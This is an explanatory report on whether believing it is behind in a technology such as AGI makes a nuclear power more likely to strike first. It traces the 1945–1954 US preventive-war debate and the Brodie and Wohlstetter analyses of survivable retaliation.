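# Does believing it is behind in a strategic technology make a nuclear power more likely to strike first?

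## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Between two nuclear-armed states, it works as long as each can still hit back after being attacked. New technologies can put that ability in doubt, including more accurate missiles, sensors that find submarines, defences that shoot down warheads and, lately, artificial intelligence. Since 1945, strategists and governments have argued about whether a nuclear power that thinks it is falling behind will attack before the gap grows.

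Suppose two states can each destroy the other's cities even after suffering an attack, and analysts in one conclude that the other is pulling ahead in a technology that might end this balance within a few years. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes one version, in which a state's artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks) disables a rival's nuclear arsenal, and the state can then threaten a nuclear strike without fearing reprisal. The question is whether the lagging state has reason to attack now, while its own missiles still work, even though it is not under attack and may never be.

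Whether a nuclear power is more likely to strike first when it believes it is behind in a strategic technology depends on the kind of attack, the attacker's position and the target. The usual terms, such as "preemptive", do not clearly distinguish any of these.

### Preemptive and preventive strikes

A preemptive strike is an attack a state makes because it believes the other side is about to attack. A preventive strike is one it makes because it expects the other side to become too strong later, though no attack is imminent. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force with Karl Mueller as lead author, distinguishes the two by the attacker's motive, which is to strike first rather than second in preemption and to fight now rather than later in prevention.

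The standard example of preemption is the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt and then Syria to avert a coordinated assault it expected from them. RAND calls it arguably the one unambiguously preemptive war in a century. Preventive attacks are also rare, but less so. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981, and the United States led an invasion of Iraq in 2003. Germany went to war in 1914 partly for preventive reasons, because its leaders expected an industrialising Russia to become too powerful to defeat.

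A government considering preemption can count the forces that already face it, but has to guess whether the enemy means to use them. Prevention requires a forecast of what the enemy will be able to do years from now, which is usually much harder. In 1914, for example, the Germans overestimated how fast Russia would grow.

The US Defense Department defines a preemptive attack as one made on "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". RAND considers this too narrow for analysis, because a government that thinks an attack is likely but not certain acts from the same motive. Political usage, by contrast, has been too broad. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 promised "preemption" against terrorists and hostile states before their threats had become imminent, which is actually prevention. The distinction matters legally because international law accepts a truly preemptive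 attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one.

Writers on AI also use "preemptive" loosely. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that fear of a rival's AGI does not justify "preemptive attacks". The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* uses "preemptive attack" for a strike meant to stop a rival's AI project. In September 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Military strikes on China's data centers*, condemned a Washington think tank for raising the idea of a "preemptive strike" on such facilities. All three are discussing what a state might do about a rival's future power, so the accurate word is "preventive". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use that word in their proposal for mutual assured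 AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening "preventive sabotage".

A state that lags in a technology and sees no attack coming has only preventive reasons to strike. It may later have preemptive reasons too, if a crisis begins and it expects an attack within days.

### First strikes and the ability to answer them

Those two terms describe why a state attacks. A first strike is the opening nuclear attack of a war, whatever its motive. If a state that is losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon at an invading army, it has made a first strike, even though it could not have destroyed the enemy's arsenal.

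A disarming strike is a first strike meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire. Strategists also call it a counterforce or "splendid" first strike. An example is a single coordinated attack on all of an enemy's missile silos, bomber bases, mobile launchers and submarines. Fearon points out that many things would have to go right at once, in an operation that nobody can test beforehand.

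The obstacle to a disarming strike is second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) worked backwards to the force this requires. A government decides how many missiles it would need for an adequate retaliation, then calculates how many it must own for that many to survive the enemy's attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 surviving missiles are enough and that the enemy's best attack would destroy three in every four. The government then needs 200. If better guidance lets the enemy destroy nine in ten, the government needs 500, or it needs to hide the ones it has. A rival's technical progress can thus weaken a deterrent even if the deterrent force itself stays the same.

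Mutual assured destruction (MAD) exists when both sides have second-strike capability. Two states that each keep missile submarines at sea, where the other cannot find them, are in this condition even if neither wants to be. Their arsenals can be unequal, as long as each side would have enough weapons left after a first strike to destroy the other.

Damage limitation means reducing the harm of enemy retaliation without eliminating it. If an attacker destroys 80 of an enemy's 100 missiles, the enemy can still retaliate with the other 20. No sane government would choose such a strike in peacetime, but it can look worthwhile in a crisis to a leader who is convinced that all 100 missiles are about to be launched.

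Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted. It is missing when both sides park their nuclear bombers on a few known airfields, because whichever attacks first catches the other's bombers on the ground. It is much stronger when each side has submarines that the other cannot find. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how a small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears that the other will attack out of fear. He asked whether this could happen even to two rational players who understood their situation.

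Crisis stability describes incentives, and governments have not always wanted it. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that Schelling advocated both stability and nuclear coercion, that the United States pursued both, and that the two aims often conflicted.

### Three positions of a worried state

"Behind" can describe several quite different situations. RAND reduces the decision to strike first to two variables: how certain an enemy attack seems if the state waits, and how much better off the state would be if it attacked first. The strike threshold is how likely an enemy attack must seem before striking looks better than waiting. The two variables differ from state to state.

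A state may be **ahead but expecting to lose its lead**. The United States was in this position from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and to a lesser degree for some years afterwards. War would do such a state less harm now than later, because its enemy can retaliate only weakly or not at all, but will be able to do more damage each year. The argument for preventive war is strongest when leaders also think that war is coming anyway. American officials considered attacking the Soviet Union in the decade after 1945 and China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, but the United States attacked neither.

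A state may be **equal in retaliatory power but behind in a new technology**. An attack would lead to the immediate destruction of its cities, and it may lose nothing by waiting. The lag takes away none of its weapons. The risk of waiting depends on whether the technology affects its retaliatory forces and, if it does, whether the state can repair the damage in time by building more missiles, hiding them better or finding other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. It lags in nearly everything, but the thousands of extra American warheads still do not make an invasion safe, provided that North Korea deploys its weapons so that a reasonable number would survive. Such a state has strong reasons to spend on countermeasures and spying, and perhaps to sabotage its rival's work. It has very little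 reason to start a nuclear war, because that would immediately bring the destruction it fears later.

A state **already unable to retaliate reliably** might have a few dozen missiles at known sites and one vulnerable command centre. In calm times it gains nothing by attacking, because a force too weak to survive a first strike is usually also too weak to disarm anyone. But if its leaders believe in a crisis that the rival is about to strike, they expect to lose any missiles they do not fire, and firing first might at least limit the damage. The rival can work this out too, and may decide to disarm the weaker state before it panics. Either side might therefore strike preemptively. The weaker state does have alternatives to firing first. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system. This is an attempt to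 make retaliation certain again, at some risk of a launch by mistake.

The hardest case is a state that can retaliate today but expects to lose that ability. It has the same reasons for restraint as the second state, but it expects to end up in the third state's position.

Lagging in a technology, losing the ability to retaliate, and believing that either is about to happen are separate things. Leaders act on the belief, which may be wrong. Mueller makes this point about AGI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. As the editors summarise him, a disarming strike using AI could be a technical fantasy, but the fear that a rival was close to being able to launch one could still set off a preventive attack. A government may also fail to notice that its deterrent is eroding, and so have no motive to act.

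### What the attack would hit

"Striking first" often suggests an attack on nuclear forces, but a state that worries about a technology has other targets.

A disarming strike targets a rival's nuclear forces. Destroying them would remove the immediate danger, but if too many survive, the rival will retaliate with them.

The technology programme itself, including its laboratories, reactors, data centres and engineers, is a different target. The Osirak raid was an attack of this kind. The 1990 assassination of Gerald Bull, an engineer who was building a "supergun" for Iraq that could have reached Israel, was another, on the smallest scale. The current proposals concern AI. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that the Chinese newspaper attacked, wrote a report on what Washington might do if China reached AGI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data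 centers to prevent development of AGI*, he considers sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and, as a last resort, missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous option.

The last kind of target is a third territory or supply on which the programme depends. In 1962 the United States considered attacking Soviet missiles in Cuba, which overlaps with the first kind because the missiles were part of the Soviet nuclear force. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, is the obvious candidate now. A state that sets out to seize a resource can end up at war with a great power. Japan needed oil in 1941 because of an American embargo, planned to take it by conquering Southeast Asia, and attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering, though RAND classes this as opportunistic aggression, not prevention,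 because the underlying aim was conquest.

Bombing a data centre with conventional weapons is not a nuclear first strike, because it uses no nuclear weapon and leaves the victim's arsenal intact. That intact arsenal makes the raid very dangerous if the victim is a nuclear power, unlike Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. The victim can retaliate, perhaps at first by bombing the attacker's own data centres or the bases used for the raid. Each government then has to consider whether its nuclear forces will be attacked next, so a preventive raid can create pressure on both sides to strike preemptively.

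Misreading an attack could speed this up. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, observes that private AI companies' products are becoming more entangled with American nuclear command systems, so an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. He adds that Washington has never declared which AI companies or computing sites it would treat as off limits, so an attacker would have to guess.

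### A closing window and a certain reprisal

One intuition is that a state is tempted to attack a rival while it still can. If the rival will be able to impose its will in five years but can be stopped today, then today is the better time to fight. Some threats that are years away can be stopped only by acting now, as Israel believed about Iraq's Osirak reactor. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states into war in this way, to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes its deterrent is about to be neutralised.

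The opposite intuition is that certain retaliation removes the temptation to strike first. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) set out the standard reasoning in *Out of the Loop*: using nuclear weapons against a state with a secure second strike may be irrational, because the likely result is one's own destruction. States can still rationally raise the risk of war to frighten an opponent into concessions, which strategists call brinkmanship. On this view, a lagging state has no good reason to strike, however fast its window is closing, because the rival's ability to retaliate today does not depend on who leads in the new technology.

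Both intuitions are incomplete. Anyone who relies on the closing window has to explain why a government would accept near-certain ruin now to avoid a possible defeat later, or show that an attack on something other than the nuclear forces would stay limited. The retaliation argument does not cover what happens when leaders stop believing that their own ability to retaliate will survive. On Rehman's account, doubt about the nuclear balance could drive arms racing and more aggressive spying while also weakening the incentive to strike first, so it does not settle the question either.

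## 1945–1954: preventive war debated while the United States was ahead

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. It kept a large lead for years afterwards, but its officials expected the lead to lose its value. Some of them, and a few well-known civilians, argued for preventive war before that happened. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen compiled stockpile figures for both countries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2010, using declassified records for the United States and estimates for the Soviet Union.

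| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

The American lead in number of bombs was still growing in 1954, but officials worried about how many Soviet bombs could reach American cities. In mid-1950 very few could, since Soviet bombers could get to the United States only on one-way missions, and the alternative was to smuggle bombs into harbours on merchant ships. But the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy completed in April 1950, predicted that the Soviet Union would be capable of a devastating surprise attack by 1954. It said that more American bombs would make retaliation surer but would not change the basic problem.

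### Who wanted to use the lead

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project that built the American bomb, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let no country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons. It would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before the country became a threat. Groves put this as a hypothetical, and he saw no hurry because he expected the Soviet Union to take fifteen or twenty years to build a bomb, though it took only four.

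The British philosopher Bertrand Russell is probably the most famous participant in the debate, and scholars still dispute what he wanted. In an article of October 1945, he proposed that the United States form a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join it. He believed war would be justifiable if the Soviet government still refused after being given time to think. In November 1948, he told an audience at Westminster School in London that continued Soviet aggression would leave three possibilities. The West could fight before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and win fairly quickly, fight afterwards and win at terrible cost, or submit. Newspapers reported that he had called for war. Russell replied in a letter to *The Times* that he had urged only that the West be ready to use force and make this plain to the Russians.

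Ray Perkins, a philosopher who examined the record in 1994, broadly accepts that defence: Russell wanted a conditional threat and expected it to work. That is harder to reconcile with a private letter of May 1948, in which Russell said he did not expect the Russians to yield without war, and that a war would be worth fighting even if they first overran Western Europe. In the early 1950s he denied ever having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he said the charge was entirely true. He said he had hoped the Russians would give way, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. This last account is probably the fairest, because someone who sincerely threatens preventive war is committed to fighting one if the other side refuses. The dispute is therefore mostly about how likely Russell thought a refusal was, and his answer seems to have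 varied.

The evidence that John von Neumann, the mathematician who co-founded game theory and advised the American weapons programme, favoured preventive war is thinner. He is usually quoted as saying that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, he would ask why not one. The quotation comes from Clay Blair's obituary of him in *Life* in February 1957, some seven years after the supposed remark. It is consistent with his testimony to a Senate committee in 1955 that he was violently anti-communist and a good deal more militaristic than most people. But he seems never to have published an argument for preventive war, and there is no known text in which he derived one from game theory.

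Military officers' argument for preventive war grew out of a doctrine older than the atomic bomb. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) explains that airpower theorists believed no defence could stop a bomber fleet, so the side that attacked first had a great advantage. General Orvil Anderson wrote this view into an official American report on the air war against Japan, published in 1947. He argued that an enemy who builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction has already committed an act of war, and that destroying that force before its use is "defensive action and not aggression". Anderson taught the same doctrine as commandant of the Air War College from 1947.

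A more official version reached the White House. In December 1947 a board under Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported on the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. The board held that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against surprise atomic attack, and that the United States must be ready to take them before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, forwarded the report with these paragraphs bracketed for the president's attention, and noted that the decision was a political one. Defense Secretary James Forrestal's covering letter concerned a law that would make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile reads this as a proposal for preventive war, but much of it would cover only preemption, depending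 on how early an enemy can be said to be preparing an attack, which the officers often left vague.

Support for preventive war did not divide neatly by service. Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, an adviser to Compton's board, recommended a heavily nuclear preventive war in a classified memorandum of April 1948. In October 1949, when the Navy was fighting the Air Force over budgets, he told Congress that mass bombing of cities was immoral. Many officers also assumed that Soviet leaders reasoned as they did and would open any war with a surprise attack on American cities. Gentile calls this "reverse-preventive war". Officers could therefore argue for striking first because the Russians would otherwise do so, which is close to the reciprocal fear that Schelling later analysed.

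The argument for preventive war became a public scandal two months into the Korean War, after Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech at the Boston naval shipyard on 25 August 1950. He told the crowd that Americans should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", and invited them to become "aggressors for peace". According to the online history *What Are We Waiting For*, Matthews compared this with the American Revolution, whose leaders had also started a war in a good cause. He emphasized forcing the world into peace more than the shrinking American lead. He received a good deal of supportive mail.

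The State Department immediately disavowed the speech and said it had not cleared the text. The Defense Department had cleared it, according to the National Guardian (1950), a left-wing weekly critical of Matthews. President Harry Truman publicly contradicted his Navy Secretary in a national broadcast on 1 September, saying that the United States did not believe in preventive war, which he called "the weapon of dictators", according to *No War Unless Russia Wills* (1950) in the Wanganui Chronicle, a New Zealand newspaper.

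General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, relieved Anderson of his post within the same few days, after Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview. The press quoted Anderson as saying that, if ordered, he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote to him soon afterwards that the dismissal had put Anderson's view before the nation more forcefully than would otherwise have been possible.

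### How the government stated the case and rejected it

Truman's advisers had already considered preventive war in secret. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the team that wrote NSC 68, which set out four courses: carry on with existing programmes, withdraw into isolation, go to war, or build up American and allied strength quickly. The section on war begins with its supporters' argument that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and refrained from open fighting only because that suited it. Some added that democracies would never mobilise their resources unless a war forced them to. Nitze's team called this "a powerful argument in the light of history".

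NSC 68 rejected preventive war, first on military grounds. The case for war assumed that an American attack could gain a decisive advantage. But in 1950 the United States could mount an effective offensive only with atomic weapons, and the drafters did not expect an atomic attack alone to make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia. The long war that followed would wreck Western Europe, which the United States was trying to protect.

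The drafters' other reasons concerned legitimacy. They thought that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Doubts that the war was just would be even more widespread abroad, especially in Western Europe, and would make it hard to build a decent international order after a victory. The drafters held that the difficulty of measuring these considerations did not make them less important.

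The National Security Council paper rejects preventive war but allows preemption, as this report uses those terms. It rules out any attack that is not demonstrably a counter-attack to a blow "on its way or about to be delivered". In a parenthesis, it advises the country to be alert enough to strike with full weight, if possible, before the Soviet blow lands.

NSC 68 also rejected a proposal close to Russell's, noting that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority as a threat to coerce the Soviet Union into agreements. It recommended a rapid build-up instead, in the hope of pushing the danger year of 1954 further off. The country could afford this, since in 1949 it had spent only about 6 percent of its national product on its armed forces, against 14 percent in the Soviet Union. American military spending roughly tripled after the Korean War began.

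Preventive war remained an issue in the early 1950s. In 1951, State Department planners included a public campaign to "resist pressures for preventive war" among the steps to take if the Korean armistice talks broke down. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. *The Coming National Crisis*, an Air Force study from the same month, warned that the United States would soon be in a militarily unmanageable position and argued that, before then, the country should face decisions that might involve general war.

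Dwight Eisenhower, president since January, argued in a memorandum of 8 September 1953 to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that deterrence required the United States to be ready at every moment to inflict greater losses than it would suffer. If that contest went on indefinitely, its cost would drive the country either to war or into some form of dictatorship. In such circumstances, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". He was describing where an endless arms race might lead, in a discussion of what the public needed to understand about the danger, though the sentence is often quoted alone as if he were recommending war. Still, he thought the country might have to consider preventive war at a time when it had more than a thousand bombs.

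In the spring of 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs briefed President Eisenhower on a paper that raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this went against every principle on which the nation had been founded. That June, Eisenhower asked a meeting of senior officers to suppose they had won such a war, and then to say what they would do with a ruined, starving territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. In August he told reporters he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. The basic national security policy that his advisers drafted in December 1954, and that he approved in January 1955, required the United States and its allies to "reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war".

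Accounts differ on how much support preventive war had. Brodie later described it as a live issue among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the standard study, found such thinking surprisingly widespread. The claims are compatible because Brodie meant citizens who wanted a war, while Trachtenberg had read declassified papers by officials who took the reasoning seriously but did not always accept its conclusion. Trachtenberg also argued that the expected shift in the nuclear balance affected policy even though nobody ordered an attack. In the winter of 1950–51, with rearmament barely begun, American leaders avoided widening the Korean War partly because they felt unready for a general war. By 1953 they had much larger forces and were more willing to risk escalation.

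### Why the United States did not attack

Mutual assured destruction cannot explain the restraint, because American leaders held back while their own cities were still nearly safe from atomic attack.

A better explanation, at least for the early years, is that they did not expect to win quickly. In 1949 a committee of officers under Air Force Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon made the first systematic estimate of what the planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities, lasting about 30 days, would do. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) gave estimates of as many as 2.7 million people killed, another 4 million injured, and a 30 to 40 percent loss of Soviet industrial capacity, though not a permanent one. The committee concluded that the attacks would not by themselves make the Soviet Union capitulate or critically weaken its leaders' control. They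 would confirm for most Soviet citizens what propaganda had told them about foreign powers, and increase their will to fight.

These results assumed that every bomb reached its target, so the real outcome would probably have been worse for the United States. The Joint Chiefs had ordered a separate study of whether that assumption was realistic. Harmon's committee still thought the advantages of using atomic weapons early in a war would be "transcending", because nothing else could do serious damage so fast. Its findings supported using atomic bombs in a war that had already begun, but undercut the idea that the bombs alone could win one.

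The shortage of bombs explains American restraint less well in the later years. The stockpile grew tenfold between 1949 and 1954, and the United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device in 1952. If scarcity had been the main restraint, advocates of preventive war should have prevailed around 1953, when an American attack would have been far heavier and Soviet retaliation was still limited. Interest within the military revived then, but Eisenhower rejected the idea.

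The Soviet army was a more lasting obstacle. Harmon and colleagues concluded that the atomic offensive would not seriously impair its ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would weaken it later. Time's *Background For War* (1950) argued that Soviet leaders could then abandon their bombed cities and govern from the capitals and industrial regions of Western Europe. The United States would have to bomb those cities too, invade against a large army that had its own atomic bombs, or leave the continent in Soviet hands. The article concluded that the facts of 1950 made preventive war "military nonsense", so the moral question might not even arise. The Soviet army thus provided some of the protection that a second-strike capability gives a nuclear power, because it could respond to an attack by taking Paris even though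 the Soviet Union could not destroy New York.

The allies therefore mattered a great deal. They would suffer most of the Soviet response, and American bombers depended on their territory. The first American plan for war with the Soviet Union, drawn up in 1946, relied on air bases in Britain, Egypt and India. Washington could hardly have launched a full offensive from British airfields without British consent, and Britain might have refused consent for a war of choice. It is hard to measure how much this influenced Truman, but NSC 68 refers repeatedly to European opinion.

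The moral objection is harder to test, because through 1950 there were also military reasons not to attack. Truman, Ridgway and Nitze's team all stated it, some of them in secret papers not meant to please the public, which suggests that they meant it. The objection applied to starting a war but did not extend to killing civilians on a huge scale once one had begun, and the same government planned attacks on 70 cities. The 1954 episode offers slightly better evidence. By then an American attack would have been much more destructive and the Soviet army was less of an advantage, yet Ridgway still objected on principle, and Eisenhower doubted that victory would be worth having. But the Soviet Union could also do more damage to the United States by then, so this case does not isolate the moral motive either.

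Lastly, many officials doubted that waiting was as dangerous as the advocates claimed. American planning studies of the late 1940s held that Soviet leaders would avoid a major war for several years, and that any such war would come through miscalculation. NSC 68 gave a much more alarming assessment, but it too held that rearmament could delay the danger. Time magazine argued that the United States would have a better chance in a war in 1953 than in 1950, despite a smaller atomic lead, if 60 good divisions were by then defending Western Europe. If that was right, the overall American position could improve while the atomic lead shrank, and the advocates, who judged the balance of power by atomic weapons alone, were wrong to think the window was closing.

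None of these reasons alone explains the whole decade. The Soviet army and the option of rearming probably mattered most in 1950, since both feature heavily in the secret papers and would have mattered even to a leader without moral scruples. By 1954, Eisenhower's doubts about the value of victory seem to have mattered more.

The Soviet Union was behind and had no bomb for four years. It faced an adversary that was planning atomic attacks on its cities, and it had good reason to fear what the American lead might become. It responded by keeping a large army in Europe and building a bomb as fast as it could. No known evidence shows Stalin planning to attack the United States before the gap widened. The proposals for preventive war came from Americans, who were ahead but expected the Soviet Union to catch up. When Nitze's team imagined an isolated America that had fallen far behind and faced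 a Soviet-dominated Eurasia, they thought many of its citizens might come to favour a surprise attack out of desperation. They also thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to wait to be attacked.

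## 1946–1967: why survivable retaliation became the test of stability

Most advocates of preventive war judged American safety by counting bombs. Bernard Brodie had argued in 1946, when the Soviet Union had none, that once both sides were armed, the count would matter much less than whether the victim of an attack could still retaliate. In *Implications for Military Policy*, an essay in the book *The Absolute Weapon*, Brodie (1946) responded to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's claim that the atomic bomb was a weapon for aggressors that depended on surprise and terror. Brodie wrote that this was true only if the aggressor had no need to fear retaliation. Otherwise the aggressor would suffer more destruction in victory than any country had ever suffered in defeat, and would gain little from having burned the enemy's cities hours or days before losing its own.

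Until then, he wrote, the main purpose of the American military had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He argued that a good chance of retaliation, or even a belief that there was one, would be enough to achieve this. If both sides could retaliate, having more bombs than the other would make relatively little difference.

Brodie then considered when an aggressor would have little to fear. A monopoly was the obvious case, but he expected the American monopoly to be short. A secret monopoly would be worse, and could arise if all countries had agreed to give up the bomb and one had cheated, perhaps only because it suspected the others of cheating. He also worried about a lead in delivery technology. One or two countries would probably get far ahead in long-range rockets, which might give them an enormous advantage for a time. But he thought such a lead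 would count only up to "a certain common level, beyond which additional development may matter little". On this view, being behind becomes much less dangerous once a country can reach its enemy.

His remedy was a retaliatory force kept apart from the rest of the country. It would occupy many large, widely separated reservations, with bombs and aircraft or rockets stored underground where possible. It would have its own communications. Its commander would have authority to act once he was certain the country was under atomic attack, because by then the supreme command might have been wiped out or cut off.

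Brodie thought war was still possible despite all this. He expected strong pressure to use the bomb once a war between great powers had begun. Either side might fear that its ability to use its bombs would decline as the fighting went on, and so use them while it could. The side with the weaker industry would be tempted to use them to bring its opponent down to its own level. He therefore saw a motive for a state that was behind to use nuclear weapons first, but that motive arose in a war that had already started.

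### Bombers on the ground

Brodie assumed that a country could make retaliation likely if its generals planned for it. In the early 1950s, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that would carry out an atomic offensive, had many more bombs than the Soviet Union, but it planned to fight from airfields that Soviet bombers could easily reach. Analysts led by Albert Wohlstetter at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, discovered how dangerous this was while studying where to put air bases. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) examined the bombing force that the Air Force expected to have from 1956 to 1961.

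The core of that force was about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, including reconnaissance versions. In peacetime most of SAC would be on 30 bases in the United States. A B-47 could attack a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but the American bases were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. When war began, nearly all the combat-ready medium bombers would therefore fly to a network of about 70 overseas bases. They would operate from about half of these and use the others as stopping points.

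Wohlstetter's team compared ways of basing the bombers using four distances from each base: to its targets, to the best places to enter Soviet air defences, to its source of supplies, and to the airfields from which the Soviet Union could attack it. A base closer to its targets saved fuel and tankers but was easier to bomb. The team estimated the combined effect of these distances on cost and losses in an atomic war in which the Soviet Union attacked SAC while SAC was carrying out its own attack.

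The team concluded that the arrangement planned for 1956 would be extremely vulnerable, and that most of the force was likely to suffer serious damage on the ground. Better defences at the overseas bases would help, but each improvement in Soviet weapons would make the bases more vulnerable again. Flying every mission from the United States with aerial tankers would avoid the danger, but would cost so much that the Air Force could afford much less striking power. The team preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and have them land overseas only to refuel, so that each would spend a small fraction of the time on an exposed airfield. Even then, the bombers at home needed earlier radar warning and faster evacuation. The Air Force had already begun to move in this direction, and adopted refuelling bases for some of its medium bombers.

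In 1954 the United States had roughly eleven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. If the RAND estimates were roughly right, a competent Soviet surprise attack could still have wrecked most American bombers. Nobody could test whether Soviet commanders were able to carry out such an attack, or had even thought of it. But a large lead in weapons had clearly not guaranteed the ability to retaliate.

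RAND's next major study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), extended the argument to bases in the United States, which new Soviet long-range bombers and thermonuclear weapons could threaten. It called matching the Russians plane for plane "in the strict sense, irrelevant to the problem of deterrence", because a single atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy many modern jets on the ground. A large, unprotected force could even be worse than a small one, because the enemy would have much to fear from it in the air and could win only by hitting it first.

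RAND staff also considered whether the United States could make up for its vulnerable bombers by planning to strike preemptively, and thought it could not. An American president would need time and wide consultation to decide, and the secret might leak. Even a preventive war would require protected bombers, to deter the Soviet Union from attacking while the United States got ready. About fifty protective measures, including more radar, faster evacuation and shelters, would cost only roughly 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defence.

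Official war games had been more reassuring. In these, the Soviet attack usually devastated the United States but left it able to hit back, largely because the designers had assumed that SAC would get plenty of warning. RAND's analysts objected that a sensible enemy would fly around American defences. They also warned against assuming that an enemy would never gamble. In November 1941, American staff officers had thought a Japanese attack improbable because they judged it too risky for Japan. Japanese planners had spent months arguing about whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, and Japan attacked even though most of them favoured the lower figure.

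### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

These studies were secret. Wohlstetter made the argument public after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Many Americans took Sputnik as proof that their country had fallen behind, and their government responded by speeding up its bomber and missile programmes. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) thought this response confused prestige with deterrence. Matching Soviet rockets might restore American prestige, but deterring an attack required forces that could strike back after one. In RAND's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy*, he later described himself as the inventor of the distinction between "first-strike" and "second-strike" forces.

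Wohlstetter also argued against people who thought deterrence was automatic. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would probably never leave the ground. Even if each had its own airfield and an extremely strong shelter, he estimated that any one of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

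A retaliatory force, he argued, has to clear six hurdles.

1. It must operate in peacetime for years, at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms. Spreading out bombers soon becomes too expensive. A squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing 16 million might destroy it. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker still had a cost advantage of about ten to one.
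2. It must survive the attack. Bombers on alert behind a radar network could do this against other bombers, but not reliably against missiles, which gave much less warning. Missiles in shelters and on submarines had better prospects.
3. Its leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order through. Submarines and airborne bombers are hard to hit but also hard to reach by radio, and the enemy may jam the signal or destroy the command centre.
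4. It must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission. Most American bombers could not do this in the early 1960s without some help from overseas bases.
5. It must get past fighters and anti-aircraft or anti-missile defences. Missiles built small so that they are easy to hide or move can carry fewer decoys.
6. It must destroy targets that the enemy has sheltered, dispersed or evacuated. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000. Against strong blast shelters it might take 60, and against shelters deep in rock more than a thousand.

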